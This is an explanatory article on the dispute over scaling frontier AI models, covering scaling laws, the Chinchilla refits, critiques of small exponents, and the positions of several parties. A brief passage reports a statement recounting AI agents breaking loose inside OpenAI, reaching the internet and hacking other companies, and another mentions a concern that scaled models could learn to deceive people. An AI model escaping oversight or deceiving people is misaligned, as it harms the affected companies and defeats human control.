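# Must frontier AI models keep scaling? The dispute over progress, safety, present harms and existential risk

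## What is being disputed, and by whom?

Scaling, in artificial intelligence (AI), means improving a model by increasing its parameters, its training data or the computation used to train it. AI companies have improved language models largely in this way since May 2020, when OpenAI announced GPT-3. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, the essayist Gwern described GPT-3 as more than ten times larger than any previous neural network, and remarked that the extra size kept improving performance where many people had expected the gains to stop. People now dispute whether further scaling will keep improving models, whether AI could advance without it, whether making AI safe requires it, and whether its harms and risks are acceptable. The parties range from a chief executive to a linguist, and a person's fears about AI do not reliably predict their view of scaling.

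### Models and compute

A language model is a program that predicts text. Given the beginning of a passage, it assigns a probability to every word, or fragment of a word, that might come next. By choosing one, adding it to the passage and predicting again, it can write an answer to a question or a working piece of software. Its predictions depend on adjustable numbers called parameters, of which GPT-3 had 175 billion. A computer sets these numbers during training. It runs the model over a large body of text, called the training data, measures how far each prediction was from the word that actually followed, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce this error, which is called the loss. Researchers who train models of different sizes can fit a curve, called a scaling law, that relates loss to model size, amount of data or compute.

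Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run a model. Engineers measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each one an addition or multiplication of two numbers. A larger model needs more operations per word, and more training data means more words to process, so a developer with a fixed budget has to trade model size against data. In *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems*, the researcher Beren (2026) compares this to photography, where a wide aperture with a short exposure can give as good a picture as a narrow aperture with a long one.

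A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. GPT-3 was a frontier model in 2020, but newer models have long since surpassed it.

Developers can add compute at three points in a model's life. The first and broadest is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text of every kind during a long run on a great many chips. Next is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks such as mathematics problems or programming jobs, a person or a program scores the outputs, and training strengthens the behaviour that scored well. More compute at this stage allows more attempts. The last is inference, the use of the finished model. A model can use more compute on a question by writing a longer chain of reasoning before it answers, or by trying several answers and selecting one. A company pays for pretraining once per model, but for inference every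 time somebody asks a question.

Beren observes that since GPT-3 the industry has stayed committed to the word "scaling" while its meaning has moved from parameters to compute and data, and then to reinforcement learning and longer reasoning at inference. So someone who says scaling is dead and someone who says it is thriving may be talking about different stages. *Is AI progress slowing down?* (Narayanan, Kapoor and Ströbl, 2024) describes such a shift of opinion, with industry insiders writing off larger models and turning to inference instead. It considers writing off larger models premature.

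Distillation, which means training a model, usually a smaller one, on the outputs of a stronger one, complicates matters further. A distilled model can be small and cheap to run but still get much of its ability from a large model that someone else paid to train.

### Extinction, present harms and two research traditions

Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. With AI, the fear is usually of a system that becomes more capable than people, pursues goals nobody intended and escapes human control. Present harms are those that AI systems and their production already cause. In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2024) lists bias and its effect on social justice, misinformation from deepfakes, threats to privacy and intellectual property, and models' energy use and carbon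 emissions. In *Views on AI aren't binary*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) include the mistreatment of workers.

Some of the terms used in the dispute are confusing. Bristow and colleagues note that some people use "existential" for threats to the survival of a particular person or community, rather than to the survival of the species. The older labels "near-term" and "long-term" are also misleading, because bias will persist for the foreseeable future and many of those who fear superhuman AI expect it soon. Häggström pointed out in 2024 that estimates of the time until it arrives had fallen from decades to single-digit numbers of years.

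Two research traditions address these worries. AI safety centres on failures of capable systems, including loss of control, and AI ethics on justice and accountability in systems now in use. Bristow and colleagues trace AI ethics to work on algorithmic bias, critical theory and the social study of science, and AI safety to mid-twentieth-century problems of control. Their members overlap. Häggström has aspired for more than a decade to work in both, though his contributions are mostly in safety. Both fields now study large language models. Bristow and colleagues find that people in both traditions worry about competitive pressure and weak accountability in the industry, and often support the same policy proposals.

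In 2023, critics of open letters about extreme risks from AI argued that the letters diverted attention from harms already happening (the distraction argument). Researchers have since tried to measure whether this happens.

### Four claims that people run together

A defender of scaling may be making one or more of four claims, each of which needs its own evidence: that larger models will keep getting better, that progress would stop without scaling, that safety would suffer without scaling, and that the gains justify the harms.

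The prediction that larger models will keep getting better has a modest and an ambitious form. According to Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024), in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, the modest form is that a model's error falls along a regular curve as compute grows, and the ambitious form is that new cognitive abilities appear unexpectedly as the error falls. They consider only the modest form testable, because nobody who holds the ambitious one can specify which abilities will appear or when. *Scaling Down the Scaling Laws* (2026) stresses that each further unit of parameters, data or compute reduces error by less than the one before.

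In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, writes that scaling laws have "over a decade of empirical evidence" behind them. If they hold for another year or two, he expects them to produce what he calls powerful AI, the equivalent of a country full of geniuses inside a data centre. He describes the laws as predicting general cognitive ability, which is a much broader claim than that they predict loss.

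The claim that progress would stop without scaling assumes that no alternative could take its place. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superhuman AI would kill us all, do not accept it. In *Could LLMs advance all the way to superintelligence?*, a page on the book's website, they say it is unclear whether large language models (LLMs) can reach superintelligence, but that other approaches may do so soon even if LLMs do not. A plateau in today's method would therefore do little to reassure them.

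Sara Hooker, co-founder of the start-up Adaption Labs, rejects the idea that progress depends on very large models. In a talk featured in AI Engineer's *Gradient-Free Continual Learning* (2026), she granted that frontier models remain large and may do better on a small portion of unusual tasks. But she argued that developers can now get more performance per FLOP from other uses of compute than from a bigger pretraining run, and that they can make further improvements through training recipes, algorithms and choices of data.

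When people say that safety would suffer without scaling, some mean that researchers need capable models to learn how such models go wrong. Others mean that if careful companies fall behind, careless ones will set the standard. Amodei has expressed versions of both views. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he writes that slowing AI made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak for anyone to learn much about the dangers from them; he now thinks the time gained by slowing down would be well spent. People also disagree about what "safety" covers. Bristow and colleagues object that reserving the word for extinction implies that discrimination by an AI system in law enforcement is not a safety matter for those who suffer it.

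Deciding whether the gains justify the harms requires a moral judgement as well as estimates of how large the gains and harms will be and who will receive them, so a scaling law alone cannot settle the question. Some people may want the work to stop because they believe larger models will keep improving. Häggström, for example, mentions the concern that a further scaled-up language model could cross some threshold and learn to deceive people systematically. Others may object to discrimination or pollution without holding any opinion on whether scaling still works.

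### Where the parties stand

Anthropic's leaders fear loss of control over AI, but the company also buys enormous amounts of compute. Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026), in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*, reported $417 billion in future leases for compute and infrastructure, citing the company's filing for a stock-market listing. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put Anthropic's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion. Amodei wants the industry to slow how fast models gain capabilities, without halting training. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", and concedes that being ahead accelerates the field. Mowshowitz concluded from the October filing that Anthropic would admit outside evaluators on its own but would slow down only together with its rivals.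 In November Amodei announced voluntary first steps towards the rules he proposes.

Yudkowsky and Soares share the fear of losing control, but they want an international halt to developing superhuman AI. Their latest statement, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026), looks back on a year in which AI agents broke loose inside OpenAI, reached the internet and hacked other companies.

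Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Emily Bender, a linguist, put present harms first. In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), they and two co-authors asked whether language models can be too big. They recommended weighing the environmental impact and financial cost before building one, and encouraging research in directions other than ever larger models. Their environmental and financial objections would stand even if larger models kept improving. Bender has been scathing about the attention given to extinction. Bristow and colleagues cite a July 2023 essay in which she remarked that elites are unlikely to be harmed by AI before everyone else.

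Hooker's chief concern is who gets to do research at the frontier. Large pretraining runs favour whoever owns a huge cluster of chips in one place, while inference can run on more scattered machines. She predicts that frontier labs will not increase the size of their pretrained models another fourfold under the current architecture, though a new architecture could change that. She has also doubted that compute is a good proxy for danger, and in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) she calls the relationship between compute and risk highly uncertain and rapidly changing. She has a commercial stake in the dispute through Adaption Labs, which is trying to build systems that need less computing power and had raised $50 million when Fortune (2026) profiled it.

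Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor regard AI as a "normal technology", closer to electricity than to a coming superintelligence. They give more weight to entrenched discrimination and concentrated power than to extinction. In December 2024, they and a third computer scientist said it was too early to declare the end of scaling, even though its end could be taken as proof that the excitement about AI was misplaced.

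| Party | Main worry | View of scaling | Statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Loss of control, misuse, economic disruption | It works and should continue, at a slower and coordinated pace | Amodei, November 2026 |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Human extinction | It may or may not lead to superintelligence; nobody should build that by any method | Yudkowsky and colleagues, September 2026 |
| Gebru and Bender | Present harms | Developers should weigh its costs first, and research should look beyond it | Joint paper, 2021; Bender's essay, July 2023 |
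| Hooker | Narrow access to frontier research | Larger pretraining runs are no longer the best use of compute | AI Engineer, 2026 |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Discrimination, concentrated power | It is too early to declare larger models finished | *Is AI progress slowing down?*, December 2024 |

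## What do scaling laws predict, and what do they leave open?

Engineers fit a scaling law to a set of small training runs and use it to estimate the loss that a larger one will reach. The law does not predict which tasks the larger model will be able to do or how valuable those tasks are. Much of the argument over whether scaling "works" arises because people switch between loss, ability and value without saying so.

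### Two laws that disagreed about data

Researchers had seen regular curves of this kind since 2017, in programs for vision, speech and language. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and nine co-authors, including Dario Amodei, published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, the OpenAI paper that made the curves famous. They reported that loss follows a power law, meaning it is proportional to the model's size, data or compute raised to a small negative power. A power law appears as a straight line on a chart with logarithmic axes, where equal steps multiply a quantity by the same factor. In *Scaling Laws, Carefully*, the researcher Lilian Weng (2026) describes the laws as fundamentally about how to divide scarce compute between parameters and data.

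The 2020 paper got that division wrong. Kaplan's team estimated that the best number of parameters grows as compute to the power 0.73. A developer with ten times the compute would then make the model about 5.4 times larger but train it on less than twice as much text. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind put the exponent at 0.50, so that size and data should each grow about 3.2-fold. They tested this with Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens (words and fragments of words). As the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn recounts in *OpenAI塌房！Scaling law原作曝bug，万亿算力全白烧*, Chinchilla beat DeepMind's earlier model Gopher on the same compute budget. Gopher had 280 billion parameters but was trained on only 300 billion tokens.

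Weng's review sets out the three methods behind the Chinchilla result. Hoffmann's team trained models of several fixed sizes on varying amounts of text and picked out the lowest loss at each level of compute. They also held compute constant while varying the size of the model, which gives a valley-shaped curve with the best size at the bottom. Finally, they fitted a single formula to all their runs:

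L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. To measure L, researchers run the model on text it has not seen, take the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to each token that came next, average these and drop the minus sign. E is the irreducible loss, which would remain even with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, because nobody can fully predict what a writer will put next. A/N^α is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from limited data. A and B set how large these losses are, while α and β set how fast they shrink as N and D grow.

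Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so compute is about 6ND. Minimising the formula for a fixed amount of compute shows that the best N grows as compute to the power β/(α + β). With the constants Hoffmann's team published, the exponent is 0.46, so the best N and D grow at similar rates as compute increases.

### What the refits corrected

Hoffmann's team attributed the disagreement to how Kaplan's team had set the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers usually lower it towards the end of a run. Kaplan's team had used the same schedule and number of tokens for every model, so the losses they measured partway through were higher than if the run had been planned to stop at that point.

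In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) reproduced the 2020 law and then removed its faults one at a time, using more than 900 training runs. The result agreed closely with Chinchilla's once they corrected three faults: Kaplan's team had left out the compute spent in a model's last layer, used a warm-up period too long for small models, and not tuned the training algorithm separately for each scale. They found that careful lowering of the learning rate was not essential to this agreement.

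When Kaplan's team counted a model's parameters, it excluded embeddings, the parameters that turn tokens into lists of numbers the model can process. Embeddings make up a larger share of small models than of large ones, so a count that omits them grows faster than the true count. In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, Pearce and Song (2024) simulated the Chinchilla study with this way of counting, at the small scale of the 2020 experiments, and got an exponent close to Kaplan's. Diogo Almeida, who worked on large models at OpenAI at the time, attributes the original law to a bug, according to Wallstreetcn.

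The even split therefore looks secure for ordinary training with plenty of fresh text, since two teams reached it by different methods. The formula's constants are less certain. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) refitted the formula to 240 data points from the Chinchilla paper and estimated B at about 2,085, with a standard error of nearly 1,300. Hoffmann's team had estimated 411, but their fit had stopped too early because the fitting program averaged errors it should have added up.

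Even without a mistake of this sort, the constants depend heavily on which runs go into the fit. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) compares two experimental designs on text from Wikipedia. With the same formula, A was 4.3 million under one design and 239 under the other. Within the range of the experiments, a change in one constant can largely offset a change in another, so two quite different sets of constants may fit the same runs well but give different predictions for much larger models. Companies that train small models on very large amounts of text could be misled, because *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024) found that fits to runs with ordinary ratios of data to parameters overestimate how much the extra text will help.

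The even split also assumes that a developer can always find more text. Chinchilla's rule of thumb is 20 tokens per parameter, so a fixed stock of 5 trillion tokens would call for 250 billion parameters however much compute was available. *Quadrillion-parameter transformers and how to train them* (Vegesna, Baron and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when developers reuse a fixed stock of text. It extends the formula to account for overfitting (learning the training text too closely) and for combining several models, and finds that the best total size keeps growing with compute. For 5 trillion tokens and 10^29 FLOP, the best total size is about 7,000 times the 250 billion parameters that Chinchilla's rule gives. That much compute is some 170,000 times what Chinchilla used, so the estimate is a long extrapolation, but it shows that the advice to balance size and data depends on which of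 them is scarce.

### Ten times the compute, measured four ways

Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters (N) and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens (D). Besiroglu and colleagues recovered more precise values of the published constants from the 2022 paper's source files: E = 1.6934, A = 406.4, α = 0.3392, B = 410.7 and β = 0.2849. With these values, N^α is about 4,770, so the error from limited size is 406.4/4,770, or 0.085. D^β is about 2,890, so the error from limited data is 410.7/2,890, or 0.142. Adding both to E gives a predicted loss of 1.92.

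Now suppose a developer has ten times the compute and splits the increase evenly. Size and data each grow by the square root of ten, to about 221 billion parameters and 4.4 trillion tokens. The error from limited size falls to 0.058 and the error from limited data to 0.102, which brings the loss to 1.85. (The rounded constants in the body of the 2022 paper give 1.94 and 1.86 instead, with almost the same proportional change.)

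| Measure | Chinchilla | With ten times the compute | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 1.92 | 1.85 | 3.5% lower |
| Reducible loss (loss minus E) | 0.227 | 0.160 | 30% lower |
| Perplexity (e raised to the power of the loss) | 6.8 | 6.4 | 6.5% lower |
| Probability of a typical 100-token passage | 4 × 10^−84 | 3 × 10^−81 | About 840 times higher |

Perplexity is the number of equally likely options that would leave a model just as uncertain about the next token. The figure in the last row is so large because a small gain on each token multiplies over the length of the passage. People can therefore cite the 3.5% to argue that scaling is exhausted, or the 840 to raise money for a data centre.

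Reducible loss is probably the fairest of these measures for judging what the additional compute achieved, since no model could remove the rest. Even reducible loss falls slowly, and by the same formula, halving it would take about a hundred times Chinchilla's compute. No amount of compute could halve the whole loss, because half of 1.92 is well below E.

### Are the exponents too small?

In *The Scaling Paradox* (Forethought, 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord argues that people have misread the straight lines on scaling-law charts. In the 2020 paper, the exponent for compute is about 0.05. Halving the loss therefore takes about a million (2^20) times as much compute, and one of the paper's charts shows loss falling from 6 to 3 as compute rises a millionfold. If accuracy is defined as one divided by the loss, the compute required grows as the twentieth power of accuracy, the parameters as the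 thirteenth and the data as the eleventh. Computer scientists would rarely call a problem tractable if the resources it required grew that fast. Ord concludes that the laws show poor but predictable scaling.

He also considers whether Chinchilla makes the outlook for scaling better, and decides that if anything it makes it worse, because Chinchilla's curve of loss against compute bends away from a straight line on logarithmic axes. But the curve bends simply because loss is approaching E, the floor in the formula. The reducible part of the loss falls roughly as compute to the power 0.15, three times the 2020 exponent. Kaplan's law has no floor, so its predicted loss keeps falling, which cannot go on forever. *A Quick Note on AI Scaling Asymptotes* puts both curves on one scale, and with its constants the 2020 curve drops below Chinchilla's floor at around 7 × 10^23 FLOP, only slightly more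 compute than Chinchilla's training used. The crossing point is only approximate because the two teams used different training text.

Succi, Coveney and Hansen (2026) argue in *On the Smallness of the Large Language Models Scaling Exponents* that scaling with small exponents takes an unsustainable amount of energy. They accept that loss keeps falling and that there is no "wall". They compare language models with numerical methods for solving physical equations. To halve its error, a standard grid method needs 1.4 times the resources, and a random-sampling method, which mathematicians consider slow, needs four times. A language model with an exponent of 0.1 needs 1,024 times the resources.

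Critics had objected that the published exponents look small only because researchers ignored the floor, the part of the loss that scaling can't remove. Succi and colleagues reply that the floor matters most at the scale of today's models. If it is even 1% of the starting loss, it exceeds the part that shrinks once the resource being scaled has grown about a millionfold, and after that the total loss hardly falls. The Chinchilla constants support this, giving an effective exponent of only about 0.02 for total loss against compute at Chinchilla's size.

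The arithmetic is right, but it is a doubtful measure of failure. In solving an equation, an error that never goes away means something is wrong with the method. A language model's loss has a floor because several different words could sensibly come next, and a perfect predictor would have the same floor. Succi and colleagues concede that the comparison is loose and fall back on efficiency, which is a stronger argument, since a hundredfold increase for each halving of reducible loss is still very expensive. They also endorse a theory in which the exponent is about 4/d, where d is the number of independent directions in which the data vary. They estimate that d is around 100 for language models. If both the theory and their estimate are right, the exponent is about 0.04, and building more data centres will not change it.

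Whether the expense is unsustainable depends on what the compute costs and what the lower loss is worth, and the exponent measures neither. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Scaling Laws in AI* (Lu, 2026) proposes reading the compute in a scaling law as "logical compute", an abstract quantity that leaves out how hardware and software supply it. The practical burden then depends on how efficiently they supply it, as well as on the exponent. Ord had already considered a version of this, citing estimates that training compute grew fourfold a year while better algorithms cut the compute needed to a third each year. Together these make a twelvefold yearly gain, so a millionfold increase takes about five and a half years, instead of ten from compute alone. But he notes that better algorithms of this kind lower only the starting cost, and each further halving of the loss still costs a million times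 more than the last. Progress could therefore be fast even while each dollar buys little improvement, and it would slow down if spending stopped growing.

Ord thinks financial returns may rise much faster than technical measures of quality, and that this explains why Amodei and others were impressed by the scaling laws. They saw that companies could afford to spend thousands of times more, and that a system able to do a large part of human work would repay the expense. Value may also increase in jumps. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* raises the possibility that a $100,000 query could solve an open research problem that a $100 query could not, in which case the average gain per dollar would be a poor guide to value. It leaves open whether this happens in practice.

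### From loss to ability

Small changes in loss can accompany large changes in ability because loss is an average over every token, and most tokens are easy. Suppose that one token in a thousand is the result of a calculation, and that a better model has learned to calculate, raising the probability it gives to the right answer from 1% to 90%. Its loss on those tokens falls by 4.5, but its average loss falls by only 0.0045, a fifteenth of the gain in the Chinchilla example. Another model could lower its average loss by the same amount by guessing punctuation slightly better, and the average alone would not show which model had learned to calculate.

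Training after pretraining widens the gap between loss and capability. Jared Kaplan, now chief science officer of Anthropic, still considers loss an excellent research tool for forecasting how strong a model will be when pretraining ends. But his *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) points out that loss doesn't account for reinforcement learning. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of general capability. *Anthropic の研究* (oaoage, 2026) relays figures from Anthropic for three versions of Claude Sonnet, which had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140, and for GPT-4.5, which had a lower loss than o3 but scored lower. Amodei's broader claim for the laws therefore rests on an assumption that is not part of the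 fitted curves.

The usual argument that lower loss should bring understanding is about compression. To predict unfamiliar text well, a model has to find regularities rather than rely on memory, and the best way to capture them may be to represent whatever produced the text. Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, argued in 2023 that predicting the next token well enough means understanding the reality behind it. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin call this a tricky theoretical proposition. Researchers often support it with mathematical results about simple models, but the claim that the simplest model of some text must contain a simulation of the world goes a step further.

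In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues described what looked like direct evidence: abilities that were absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. The LaMDA model, for example, seemed to learn to argue logically, understand sports and interpret figures of speech as its loss fell. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin find Wei's definition of an emergent ability too broad, because nearly every human ability would count as emergent in a growing child. They prefer a stricter definition from Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues (2023), which requires an emergent ability to appear abruptly and at a point that is hard to predict.

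Schaeffer's team then argued that many such jumps are a mirage caused by the choice of measure. Suppose a test asks for a ten-digit answer and gives credit only if every digit is right. A model that gets each digit right 50% of the time will pass about 0.1% of the time. At 80% per digit it passes about 11% of the time, at 90% about 35%, and at 99% about 90%. The skill improves steadily, but the test score stays near zero and then shoots up. When Schaeffer's team rescored GPT-family models' arithmetic by the number of wrong tokens, the sudden jumps disappeared. They also produced artificial jumps in vision models by choosing a harsh enough measure.

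This is strong evidence against the idea that something mysterious happens inside a model at a certain size. It is less reassuring to people who have to plan for the results. For many purposes the harsh measure is the relevant one, because one wrong token can stop a program from running and one false step invalidates a proof. Smooth improvement in per-digit accuracy helps a forecaster only if someone measured it beforehand on the right task. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin likewise treat the finding as a reason to be cautious about claims of emergence, not as a refutation of all of them.

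### What would count as scaling breaking down?

Rushing and Gomez-Lavin think that only the claim about loss is testable, but they find it uninteresting by itself because hardly anyone would care about loss if it were unrelated to what models can do. The claim about new abilities is the interesting one, but its defenders can answer any failure by saying that the ability will appear in the next, larger model. Even if they named the exact abilities in advance, it would still be unclear what a test measures. A test that measures an ability in people may measure something else in a program, and there is no established theory of machine abilities to determine which. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin are objecting to the open-ended prediction, however, and a forecast of a particular score on a particular test, made before training begins, can turn out to be wrong.

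People who say scaling has broken down can mean several things, some of which are compatible with an accurate scaling law. The narrowest claim is that reducible loss has left its fitted curve. A flattening chart of total loss cannot establish this, because Chinchilla's formula predicts the flattening. A chart of loss against time cannot establish it either. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), a post from the evaluation group METR, examines figures that OpenAI published for 13 models, measured on OpenAI's own code. The loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity, had been falling by about 0.022 a year since 2022, and from February 2026 it fell by about 0.156 a year. That is hard to reconcile with a general halt, but a chart of loss against time does not show how much of the improvement came from extra compute and how much from better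 data or methods.

A second complaint is that loss keeps falling but performance on useful tasks does not improve with it. Testing this requires comparing models that differ in pretraining but had the same training afterwards, whereas o3 and GPT-4.5 were trained differently after pretraining. Other critics say that performance does improve, but too little to justify the cost. A company could stop building larger models for that reason even if loss were still falling as the scaling law predicts, and it could resume if chips became cheaper or customers paid more. Investors may also refuse to fund the next generation of data centres because the current one has not yet produced a convincing success. Compute would then stop growing, and nobody would find out whether the law would have held at larger scales.

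The evidence available in early 2026 was against the most sweeping version of the claim, that extra compute no longer helps at any stage, whether in pretraining, reinforcement learning or inference. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that more compute in initial training was still improving models and that inference compute had brought particularly large gains in mathematics, software engineering and science.

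"Scaling works" can mean that loss is still following its curve, that customers are getting more useful models, or that the next data centre will pay for itself. Evidence that loss is following its curve doesn't show that the data centre will pay for itself. Bengio and colleagues thought it plausible that progress up to 2030 would slow or plateau, continue at its recent pace, or accelerate dramatically. The possible causes they gave included shortages of data or energy and the use of AI to speed up AI research. A developer can put a shortage of data into a scaling formula, as Vegesna and colleagues did, but estimates of the electricity supply and the speed of future research have to come from other sources.

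## Does progress still depend on larger models?

Scaling laws predict performance for a fixed training method, but developers change many things from one model to the next. The laws could therefore be accurate even if most of the improvement came from better methods and data. Sara Hooker argues that this is increasingly the case.

Her argument is easy to misjudge because "larger" can refer to a model's parameter count, its training compute or its developer's total compute. Training compute here covers only the final training run, including reinforcement learning. Total compute also includes experiments, generating training data and inference for customers. A company can reduce one of these while increasing another.

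### Small models that beat large ones

In *On the Slow Death of Scaling*, Hooker disputes the assumption that more training compute always leads to better performance. Her main evidence is that new small models outperform much larger old ones. Aya 23 8B, a 2024 model from Cohere, whose research lab Hooker then led, beats BLOOM, a 2022 model with 176 billion parameters. Aya has 8 billion parameters, which is 4.5% of BLOOM's total, according to *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI* (Dubach, 2026). Meta's Llama 3 8B likewise beats Falcon 180B. Dubach reports that Hooker also plotted two years of submissions to the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking, and found that small models systematically outperformed larger ones.

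She credits much of the progress to techniques that add little training compute. Developers fine-tune a model on examples of instructions and good responses, or on people's choices between pairs of answers. They also use distillation, have the model write out its reasoning before it answers, or give it relevant documents. Longer reasoning and extra documents take more compute at inference, which a comparison of training runs doesn't count. She also doubts that scaling laws can predict performance on particular tasks, as do Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*.

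The small models saved less training compute than their parameter counts suggest. Llama 3 8B has 22 times fewer parameters than Falcon 180B, but training it took only about five times less compute, because Meta used about 15 trillion tokens and Falcon's developers used 3.5 trillion. At six operations per parameter per token, training took about 7 × 10^23 FLOP for Llama 3 8B and about 4 × 10^24 for Falcon 180B. The newsletter AI as Normal Technology has described this as a general pattern, with models getting smaller while developers train them for longer. The extra training can pay for itself because a small model costs less each time someone uses it.

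A fivefold saving is still substantial, so methods and data clearly improved. But comparing models from different years can mistake the benefits of what developers learned in between for benefits of small size. Testing whether size still helps requires comparing models that one developer built at about the same time and in about the same way. tmychow, in *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, treats the Llama 3 family as a natural experiment of this kind. Meta released eight text-only versions within eight months of 2024, ranging from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, and their benchmark scores can be related to their pretraining compute. Larger models usually score higher in such comparisons. The Varsity (2025), reporting on a talk in which Hooker asked whether bigger is better, observed that larger models outperform smaller ones on average.

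Even the Llama 3 family is an imperfect experiment, because Meta trained the two smallest models partly on the outputs of larger ones. In this process, called distillation, a large "teacher" model can supply a small "student" model with complete answers or with the probability it gives to every possible next token. Those probabilities give the student much more information than the single token that came next in a document. The student's own training bill may be tiny because it excludes the cost of building and running the teacher.

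In *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, leaves open whether a small model's training compute should include the compute used to train a large model that wrote its training data. Leaving it out hides the small model's dependence on the large one, but counting all of it attributes too much compute to the small model if the large one also helped train dozens of others and served paying customers.

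Developers can also train a new model on outputs that an existing model produced using more inference compute than users normally would. AI as Normal Technology gives the example of self-play in the board game Go, where a slow, compute-intensive search produces the moves from which a fast program learns. It describes this method as promising for computer code, where a program can check the answers, but unlikely to bring indefinite improvement in open-ended tasks such as translation.

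Hooker's examples show that a model doesn't have to be large to reach a given level of ability. They are much weaker evidence that the frontier could keep advancing if nobody trained large models, because some of the best small models depend on larger ones for their training data.

### GPT-4.5 and the claim that scaling had ended

By late 2024, no major developer had produced a model that was convincingly a major advance on GPT-4, which was nearly two years old. *Is AI progress slowing down?* quotes Ilya Sutskever, until then probably the best-known advocate of scaling, telling Reuters that the 2010s were "the age of scaling" and that everyone was now looking for the next thing.

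OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, after pretraining it with about ten times the compute used for GPT-4. No single cluster of chips was big enough, so OpenAI had to spread the training over several, according to Lockwood's *GPT 4.5*. Customers paid $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, compared with $5 and $15 for GPT-4o. Many found the model disappointing. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, told the publication Transformer that he believed OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet. OpenAI later withdrew GPT-4.5.

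This did not show that the scaling law had failed. When tmychow extended the Llama 3 trend from GPT-4 to a model with ten times the pretraining compute, GPT-4.5 was on or above the line. This comparison is rough because it applies one company's trend to another company's models. People expected too much because earlier GPT generations had each used about a hundred times the compute of the one before, so GPT-4.5 was only half a generation ahead on a logarithmic scale. Customers also compared it with newer, smaller models that had benefited from better training after pretraining, so it could be a bad purchase even if it was as good as the trend predicted.

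To explain the pause, You emphasised a shortage of chips. He estimated that OpenAI had about 500,000 at the start of 2025, and that a full GPT-generation step in training compute, to about 10^27 FLOP, would occupy at least 200,000 of them for months, leaving too few for customers and experiments. But Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5* reports that members of the GPT-4.5 team said they were no longer short of compute for the best models they could produce. They thought the bottleneck was data, and estimated that language models learn about 100,000 times less efficiently from data than people do. New data centres would do less to relieve a shortage of useful text than a shortage of chips.

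From about September 2024, developers scaled up reinforcement learning, which was cheaper than scaling up pretraining, to produce "reasoning models" that write long chains of reasoning before they answer. Epoch AI estimates that these techniques let a developer cut pretraining compute roughly tenfold without losing performance. In its illustration, a model with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of later training performs as well as one with $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of later training. Epoch calls the tenfold figure rough because it comes from limited data and varies between benchmarks.

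OpenAI followed this route with GPT-5 in August 2025. Epoch thinks the final training run very likely used less compute than GPT-4.5's, even though GPT-5 was better at many useful tasks, including coding and search. Total compute probably increased, however. Epoch estimated that OpenAI's spending on research and development compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, partly because new training methods require many experiments. GPT-5 is therefore good evidence that a smaller training run can produce a better model, but not that a company can build one with less compute overall.

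### How far can reinforcement learning go?

Toby Ord, in *How well does reinforcement learning scale?* (2025), argues that reinforcement learning would soon stop providing progress for little compute. During pretraining, a model gets feedback on every token. During reinforcement learning, it may write thousands of tokens before receiving a single score. Ord estimates that the model therefore gets less than a ten-thousandth as much information per FLOP as it does in pretraining.

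His main evidence is a pair of charts that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. Both plot accuracy on the AIME, a mathematics competition for American school students, against compute on a logarithmic axis. Increasing inference compute 100-fold raised accuracy from about 20% to 80%, while the same increase in reinforcement learning compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, getting from 20% to 80% through reinforcement learning would take 10,000 times the compute. In a later OpenAI chart covering o1 and o3, a 10,000-fold increase raised accuracy from about 26% to 88%, which fits the estimate.

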